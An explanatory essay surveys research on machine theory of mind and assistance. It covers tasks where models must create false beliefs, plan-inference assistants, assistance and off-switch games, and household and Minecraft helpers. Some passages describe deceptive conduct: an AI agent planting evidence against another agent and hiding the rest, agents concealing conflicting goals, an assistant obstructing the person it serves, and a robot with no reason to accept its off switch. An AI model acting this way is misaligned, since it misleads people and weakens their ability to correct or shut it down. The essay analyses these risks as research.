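Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), from Cambridge, Google and the research company Prolific, reversed the usual test in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. They gave players a list of beliefs and asked them to make characters hold those beliefs. Players could move characters and objects between rooms, put objects into containers and change their settings, but they couldn't tell the characters anything. The characters went wherever a player sent them and believed only what they had seen.

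Suppose the goal is for Olivia to end up in the cafeteria believing that the laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The player brings Olivia and the laptop to the break room, sends her to the cafeteria, and then moves the laptop to reception. If the player moved the laptop before sending her away, she would see it leave. Harder tasks combined up to three such goals or involved what one character believes about another's beliefs.

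Six models attempted 600 tasks. Forty people recruited through Prolific did fifteen each, after passing two practice tasks. The models worked in text, while the people dragged pictures around a screen, because people had done unexpectedly badly with text in a pilot. These are the success rates (those for true beliefs follow from the variances and differences that Slater and colleagues report):

| Player | True beliefs | False beliefs |
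|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| People | 89.4% | 54.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | 64.4% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 76.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 69.4% | 33.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 88.1% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (2024) | 85.6% | 0.0% |

GPT-5 did better than the human group at producing false beliefs, but their results on true beliefs were too close to separate. The human participants were paid volunteers who had one attempt at each task, and people with more practice or a stronger reason to succeed would probably do better. People were also a little more consistent across the five settings, which included a hospital and a wedding reception. Their success on false beliefs typically varied by about two percentage points between settings, compared with four for GPT-5.

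The two Haiku models matched people at producing true beliefs but produced one false belief in 880 attempts. This suggests that producing true beliefs requires very little theory of mind, although Slater and colleagues argue that it requires some, because the player has to make sure the character sees the relevant event. Everyone starts in the same room, so a player that simply puts things where the list says they are will often give the characters true beliefs by accident. To produce a false belief, the player has to keep the character's view of the world separate from the real one and control what the character sees.

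The researchers also turned each task into a set of questions about a finished story. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every question correctly for 84% of the false-belief tasks but could carry out only 34% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 81% to 48%. GPT-5 did not fall, with 77% on the questions and 80% on the tasks. It also succeeded at 74 tasks whose questions it got wrong, so its answers would not have reliably shown what it could do. Slater and colleagues don't know why GPT-5 differs, but suggest that training models to act as agents may help them with tasks they have to carry out.

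The other models' gap may not come from weak reasoning about minds. A player can answer questions one at a time but must achieve all the goals together, and moving a character to bring about one belief can undo another. Both people and models succeeded less often as the number of goals grew, which suggests that planning and memory contribute to the gap.

### Informing and misleading

To tell Ines about the dishwasher at the right moment, a robot has to represent that she didn't see Paul move the cup. A robot trying to hide a broken cup would need the same kind of record to sweep up the pieces while she was out. Slater and colleagues give similar pairs of examples. An assistant might draw attention to new flight data so that its user realises a friend's plane will be late. An AI agent that had done something wrong might leave evidence against another agent where people would easily find it,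 and suppress the rest.

Every model was better at producing true beliefs than false ones, which the paper presents as somewhat reassuring. But the table supports giving more weight to the trend across models.

The Haiku models from 2024 scored about 86 points lower on false beliefs than on true ones. The difference was 8 points for GPT-5 and 35 for people. Slater and colleagues note how much smaller it is for GPT-5. Whatever protection the difference offered seems to be shrinking as models improve.

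The results of this study also don't show when a model would choose to mislead someone, because the players had instructions to produce false beliefs, the characters always obeyed, and nobody had a motive. In EnactToM, some agents had private goals that conflicted with the shared one, and they were very bad at hiding them. One told its partners that it was going to close the fridge, which the team needed open, and then closed it. It may have failed to foresee how they would react, or its training may have made it open about its plans.

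A model that is weak at this kind of planning can still be harmful. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) reports that understanding how mental states cause behaviour mattered less as persuasion tasks became more natural. In ordinary conversation, a model might change someone's mind with generally effective arguments, without working out what that person believes. Working out exactly what someone believes matters more when the deceiver has to arrange what that person sees, as with Olivia's laptop.

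Observers can't tell from an agent's behavior whether it neglected to share a cabinet number or withheld it on purpose. Investigators could ask the agent what it thought its partners knew, but the answer would help only if it reflected what guided the agent's actions. Riemer and colleagues dispute the assumption that it does for language models.

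## How does reasoning about minds help a machine interpret and assist people?

Ines puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" She wants three of each but doesn't say how many. Someone who asks a companion to "hold that door" usually means the door they are walking towards, not the one they have just come through, though the words could refer to either. People leave out such details because they expect the listener to infer them from what the speaker is doing.

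### Reading a request as part of a plan

Both examples come from *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Tan, Ying and colleagues, 2024), which DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme partly funded. Their assistant, CLIPS, treats a request as a brief summary of a joint plan. It assumes that the person has a goal, has worked out what she and the assistant should each do to reach it, is doing her own part, and occasionally mentions a few upcoming steps aloud.

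To interpret a request, CLIPS runs this story backwards. For each possible goal it makes a joint plan, and uses the noisy-choice rule to calculate how likely the person's actions would be under that plan. A language model estimates how likely her words would be as a description of the next steps. In simplified form,

P(goal | actions, words) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal) × P(words | goal).

Suppose Ines fills the kettle and says, "Can you pass me the cup?" There is a measuring cup on the shelf as well as her blue one. She might be making tea, baking, or making instant soup, which she eats from a bowl. With invented numbers and equal priors:

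| Goal | Chance she fills the kettle | Chance she asks for "the cup" | From the action alone | From the words alone | From both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | 0.8 | 0.5 | 47% | 49% | 86% |
| Baking | 0.1 | 0.5 | 6% | 49% | 11% |
| Soup | 0.8 | 0.02 | 47% | 2% | 3% |

The kettle leaves tea and soup tied, and the words leave tea and baking tied. Only together do they pick out the blue cup.

CLIPS then chooses the action with the lowest expected cost over all the goals that remain possible, so it can help before it is sure which goal the person has. In one puzzle with two red doors, a person who wants one of several gems asks CLIPS to unlock a red door. It unlocks the one that leads to both the blue gem and the green one. Unlike a passive observer, CLIPS has behaviour of its own to exclude, so it draws conclusions only from what the person does. If it treated its own behaviour as part of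 her plan, having stood still so far would count as evidence that she was doing something that needed no help.

Tan and colleagues compared CLIPS with systems that used only the person's actions or only her words, with a "literal" assistant that obeyed the instruction without considering her goal, and with GPT-4V (2023). These are the results on 30 puzzles with keys, doors and four gems:

| Method | Probability given to the true goal | Share of the right helpful steps chosen | Length of the plan (CLIPS = 1) |
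|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 97% | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 83% | 1.26 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 40% | 1.68 |
| Literal assistant, efficient version | n/a | 54% | 1.55 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 37% | n/a |
| People | 0.67 | 85% | n/a |

On 25 household tasks, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. In the puzzles, its judgements correlated with those of 100 people at 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for how to help.

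The choice of puzzles accounts for part of the advantage. Tan and colleagues made the puzzles ambiguous on purpose and allowed the person only one instruction in each, because more would have made the goal obvious. Letting people give a second instruction may therefore be a simpler way to make their goals clear. The person being helped was a program that followed a joint plan, as CLIPS assumes people do. GPT-4V is also old now and saw only the final frame of each scene. CLIPS checks every possible goal in turn, which would take too long in a real kitchen, and it can't ask a question when it is unsure.

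### One score for two players

When a machine should ask a question depends on what it is trying to achieve. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem as a game between a person and a robot, now usually called an *assistance game*. Only the person knows her reward function, but both players receive the same score from it. The robot therefore does better by learning what she wants, and she does better by teaching it, even though the rules require neither.

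One of their examples shows why a person who knows a robot is watching might act differently than she would alone. She can make two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. Alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that saw this and knew nothing about her preference beforehand would infer that she probably likes paperclips a good deal more, and would make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own work is worth 0.02 less, but the robot infers that she has little preference and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Inverse planning on its own assumes that she acts as she would alone and makes two paperclips.

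A second paper from the same group, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), *The Off-Switch Game*, deals with the robot's side. The robot can act at once, propose the action and let the person decide, or do nothing. Suppose that a kitchen robot finds a half-full cup of tea on the counter. Clearing it away is worth 4 to Ines if she has finished and −6 if she hasn't, and the robot is 70% sure that she has. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 6 = 1.0 on average. If it asks and she answers sensibly, it clears the cup only when she has finished, which is worth 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. In general,

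advantage of asking = the smaller of (expected harm avoided, expected benefit kept),

which is 1.8 here. It can't be negative, and it is zero only if the robot is already certain whether the action is good or bad.

This ignores the annoyance of being asked. Suppose the penalty for asking Ines a question is 0.5, or 2 if she is on the phone. The robot could also watch a little longer, with a penalty of 0.3 for the delay, and see a cue that is right 80% of the time about whether she has finished.

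| Situation | Clear it now | Ask | Watch a little longer | Leave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% sure, Ines is free | 1.0 | **2.3** | 1.6 | 0 |
| 70% sure, Ines is on the phone | 1.0 | 0.8 | **1.6** | 0 |
| 95% sure, Ines is free | **3.5** | 3.3 | 3.2 | 0 |

I chose these numbers and others could reasonably be used, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The machine has more reason to ask when it is unsure, to watch when an interruption would be disruptive, and to act when it is confident.

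Whether the robot should ask also depends on how reliable the answer would be. In the first row, if Ines would answer wrongly more than about 16% of the time, the robot should watch a little longer instead of asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. A robot that is certain what people want, and knows that they make mistakes, has no reason to defer to them. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends this conclusion to a version where the person sends the robot a signal about her preferences. It proves that when people are fallible, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what they want.

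### What a wrong model of the person does

The calculations above are correct only if the robot has an accurate model of how Ines's behaviour depends on her wishes. As before, behaviour alone can't separate desires from mistakes, but now this has practical consequences because the robot acts on its conclusions.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give a case in which the person can do nothing to get what she wants. She and a robot are building one of two shapes, A or B, from blocks. To continue shape A, the next block has to go at the side. For shape B, it can go at the side or on top. The robot assumes that she chooses as if she were working alone, so under B it expects either placement half the time. If its initial probability for A is b, then after she puts a block at the side it is

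b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b).

If b is 25%, this comes to 40%, so the robot still believes she wants B and finishes it. If she puts the block on top instead, the robot is sure she wants B. She gets B either way, and having the robot assume she is more rational doesn't help. To fix this, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose a robot that expects her to choose informatively. It would reason that someone who wanted B would put the block on top, where it could only mean B, so a block at the side means she wants A.

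The assumption that a person is teaching can also be wrong. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, describe a robot that knows it may walk on the pavement and has to learn from a person's route whether it may also walk on the grass. If grass is allowed, a person who is just going somewhere is equally likely to take either route, while a person who is teaching walks on the grass to show this. If the person walks on the pavement, a robot that started with even odds and assumes she is just going somewhere still gives a one-in-three chance that grass is allowed. A robot that assumes she is teaching rules it out, and if she was only walking home, it has done so without enough evidence.

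Milli and Dragan proved that, under mild conditions, a robot that wrongly assumes a person is teaching does no better on any task than one that wrongly assumes the person isn't. They then tested the robots on routes that sixty people had taken through a grid with safe and dangerous colours. Half of these people had been told that a learner would see their route. As expected, the robot that assumed teaching did worst with people who weren't teaching. More surprisingly, it also did slightly worse than the other robot with people who were. Estimating how much each person was teaching made no difference. A model that predicted people's behaviour better could even lead to worse inferences about what they wanted, similar to the gap between prediction and understanding in Shah and colleagues' grids.

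Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot at least lets the person steer it, whether or not she means to teach it. This was true in their simulations of the block game. I would give more weight to the routes, because real people produced them. Milli and Dragan themselves wonder whether simpler robots might be better, if people find them easier to teach.

### Helping in a simulated home

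*Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2020) tests whether an AI agent can infer a person's goal and then help achieve it. The agent watches a simulated person demonstrate a household task once, then has to help that person do the same task in a new setting as efficiently as possible. The researchers also let real people control the simulated person being helped.

A helper that had misunderstood the task could work against the other agent, for instance by undoing its work. Puig and colleagues also observed that even correct help could give the other agent false beliefs, because the helper moved things without the agent noticing. Paul gave Ines a false belief in the same way when he put her cup in the dishwasher. A tidying robot that can't keep track of who saw what will often do the same.

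People rarely demonstrate a chore before doing it, so *NOPA* (2023) removed the demonstration. The helper has to infer the goal during the task, without knowing which objects the person needs, how many, or where to put them. *MindZero* (2026) uses the same challenge. Its helper learns to infer goals without labelled examples of mental states, and keeps revising its guess as it watches.

The largest step away from toy problems was *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which trained an assistant to help build houses it had never seen in the game Minecraft. There were more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with about ten in earlier assistance games. A standard learning method failed because most of the blocks it placed at first were wrong and lost it points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero uses a network to predict which block belongs in each position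 and what the person will do next, and a separate search procedure uses these predictions to choose a useful action.

Laidlaw and colleagues also had to choose a simulated person to train the assistant with. Simulated builders that planned for maximum reward finished about 99% of a house in ten minutes, while real people finished 80%. Builders that copied recorded human moves finished about 41%, because small errors accumulated. A combination of the two, which planned but favoured human-like moves, finished 75% and made the best training partner.

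In simulation, the resulting assistant, AssistanceZero, reduced the builder's work from 245 actions to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper reduced it only to 241. Real participants then built the same house with different helpers and rated the expert human 4.0 out of 5, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the imitator 1.7. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked that it learned from corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest of them.

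### Cooking with a partner who isn't like you

Programs that learn by playing against copies of themselves have beaten human experts at Go and other competitive games. In these games, an opponent's mistake only helps the program, but in a shared task, a partner's unexpected mistake hurts both players. The same training could therefore produce a program that works poorly with people.

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested whether AI agents work better with people after training with a model of human behavior. They used a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks put onions in pots and deliver soup. Some agents trained with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents, while another trained with a simple model that imitated recorded human players. Sixty people each played with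 one of the agents in five kitchens. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall. It was clearly ahead in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two.

The self-trained agents had habits that only their copies shared. In one kitchen they used only the top pot, and waited beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In another they would only go round the counter in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way. The agent trained with the human model could lead or follow. People partly compensated by learning the agents' habits, which probably explains why the differences between agents were smaller than in simulation.

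Agents that learned by trial and error did better with an inaccurate human model than with none, but a planner could do worse with one. The planner got stuck in loops when its simulated partner behaved according to a different human model from the one it relied on.

The imitating model contained no beliefs or desires. It copied what people tended to do in each situation, so the result is evidence for learning how partners behave, but not yet for theory of mind. Carroll and colleagues also considered whether a noisy partner might help merely by exposing an agent to more situations. They thought this unlikely but couldn't rule it out, and later work has made it more plausible. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) trained agents with varied and deliberately imperfect artificial partners and found that the benefit carried over to 40 real players.

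*Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) provides more direct evidence from language models that played Overcooked with programs as partners. Agents that reasoned about what their partner would do took 56.0 units of time on average, compared with 64.6 for agents that did not. The results varied a lot, and no people took part.

### Advisers for rescue teams

DARPA's Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) programme, planned for 2019 to 2024, aimed to build an artificial adviser that would understand a human team well enough to give it useful advice. The adviser must understand members' beliefs as well as their goals, since the best advice is often something that one member knows and another doesn't.

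*Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial in which 64 teams of three searched a damaged building in Minecraft for victims. Each member had a different incomplete map. They could leave numbered blocks as signals, but the researchers had secretly given one member a different key, so block 1 meant "no victim here" to two members and "victim here" to the third. The third member might therefore walk into an empty room because a colleague had marked it as empty, and an observer could predict this only by tracking what each person took the block to mean.

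Six research groups built systems to follow the teams, using methods that ranged from inverse planning to neural networks. The systems had to predict the team's score, infer who had which map and which key, and predict whether the misinformed member would enter a marked room. They beat guessing in nearly all cases, but no system was consistently the best. Human observers did better than the systems on all four measures, by a wider margin on false beliefs and the resulting actions.

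The human standard came from only two or three observers, who watched video and heard the team talk, while the systems mostly read a log of events. I therefore wouldn't put much weight on the exact gap between them. Language models have also changed what such a system could do with a conversation. The larger limitation is that nobody received advice in this trial, a step Freeman and colleagues planned for 2022. The trial shows that machines could infer some of what team members believed, but not that advice based on those inferences would have helped the teams rescue anyone sooner.

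### Could a helper do without it?

Much useful help requires no theory of mind. *Smart Help* (2024) notes that many robots built for social assistance, such as food delivery and healthcare, rely on simple rules. A robot that delivers lunch at noon doesn't need to infer what anyone is thinking, and if it is unsure what someone wants, it can ask. A machine can also make itself easier to understand. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) describes a version of the game Overcooked that draws arrows on the screen to show where the AI cook is about to go, so that the person can adapt.

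The case for imitation is weaker. In Minecraft, it produced a helper that people found nearly useless, perhaps because it had only a few recordings to learn from. Imitation did better in Carroll and colleagues' simulations, where its performance generally fell between that of the self-trained agents and that of the agent trained with a human model.

Almost none of these experiments required the machine to represent a false belief. The person in CLIPS's puzzles could see the whole grid, and the Minecraft builder had the blueprint. The successful helpers could all estimate the person's goal and predict fairly accurately what she would do next. These abilities are a substantial part of intuitive psychology, and there is good evidence that they improve help. There is much less evidence that attributing *beliefs* improves help, because in ASIST, where beliefs mattered most, the machines observed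 people but didn't help them.

Theory of mind isn't necessary for helping people, but it lets a robot say less. Without reasoning about Ines's beliefs, a robot could still tell her that her missing cup is in the dishwasher by announcing every object that anyone moves. But she would hear so many irrelevant announcements that she would soon switch it off. To mention only the cup, the robot has to know that she wants it and didn't see it being moved. Asking her where she thinks the cup is doesn't entirely avoid this, because the robot would first need some reason to suspect that she is mistaken.

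### Unwanted help and confident mistakes

Researchers have begun to measure whether people welcome an AI's help. *GOMA* (2024) had twelve people work with a household assistant in a simulator and rate, among other things, whether it communicated more than necessary. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) asked 73 people who played the cooking game Overcooked with AI partners whether each partner was frustrating or frequently got in their way, which the number of soups delivered would not measure.

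A helper can also identify a person's goal correctly and still help in the wrong way. Someone recovering from a stroke may want a cup but want to reach for it herself. *Smart Help* has the helper infer a person's abilities as well as her goal, then help where she is stuck. This makes the helper less likely to get in her way, but misjudging her abilities may insult her more than misjudging what she wants.

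To make any of these inferences, a machine has to watch people closely. With participants' consent, the ASIST trial collected 280 gigabytes of data from its 64 teams, including voices, video and answers to 469 survey items. A kitchen robot that records who saw what will also record when Paul came home and what he took from the cupboard. If it tells Ines about her cup, she also learns something about Paul. Asking a question collects less information than constant observation, and the person can decline to answer. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) includes what a robot remembers among the design questions for humanoids, along with what it infers about people and when it should intervene.

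The two flatmates may also want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that serves several people and learns from how each of them acts. Each person then has a reason to exaggerate what she wants so that the robot will favour her. Exaggerating is less tempting when it means accepting a worse choice in the meantime, but established voting results suggest that no method can remove the problem completely.

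A machine is most likely to misread people who differ from those it learned from. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared real Overcooked players with models trained to imitate them, and found that the models didn't cover the range of ways people play. The Minecraft assistant learned human habits from only five people. The ASIST participants had an average age of 22, and all of them played Minecraft. If a care home resident moves slowly, stops halfway and forgets what she came for, such a system would mistake her for someone with a different goal. It could assign high probability to that goal if the true explanation isn't among its candidate explanations. One safeguard is to check whether any of the candidates predicted what she did, and to have the system hold back or ask if none did, though this won't catch a wrong explanation that happens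 to fit.

All the trials described here took place in games or simulated homes. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) notes that *Watch-And-Help* stayed virtual even with people at the controls. Physical robots add errors of their own. In *What "Safe Robot" Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) calculate that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time will get 100 wrong each day. They report that versatile AI robots are still unreliable and that most robots in use do a single repetitive job. In a kitchen, a robot could fail by dropping a cup or by fetching one for the wrong reason, and the person would have to work out which had happened.

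### Knowing what Ines wants and wanting to help her

A person's behaviour in the morning often shows that they want coffee. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot should learn this without coming to want coffee itself. The robot should aim for the person to get what they want, and use the inference only to work out what that is.

A system that infers Ines is looking for her cup can use that information to bring it to her, sell her a new one or hide it. Better theory of mind therefore makes a machine more helpful only if something else already disposes it to help.

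In an assistance game, the assistant has that disposition by definition because it shares the person's score. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this is better than training chatbots to win approval, since a system can win approval by fooling people but gains nothing from fooling them if it is scored on the true goal. But they could use the true goal because each house came with a blueprint, and nobody has one for what Ines wants. For language models, they suggest writing task descriptions and having a second model judge whether the first has completed the tasks, which moves the difficulty to the descriptions and the judge.

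Small changes to the score can affect whether an assistant helps a person or obstructs her. At one stage, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself, because this made learning easier. They warn that an assistant trained this way might learn to stop the person from building so that it could place her blocks instead. To do this, it would need to know exactly what she was trying to build.
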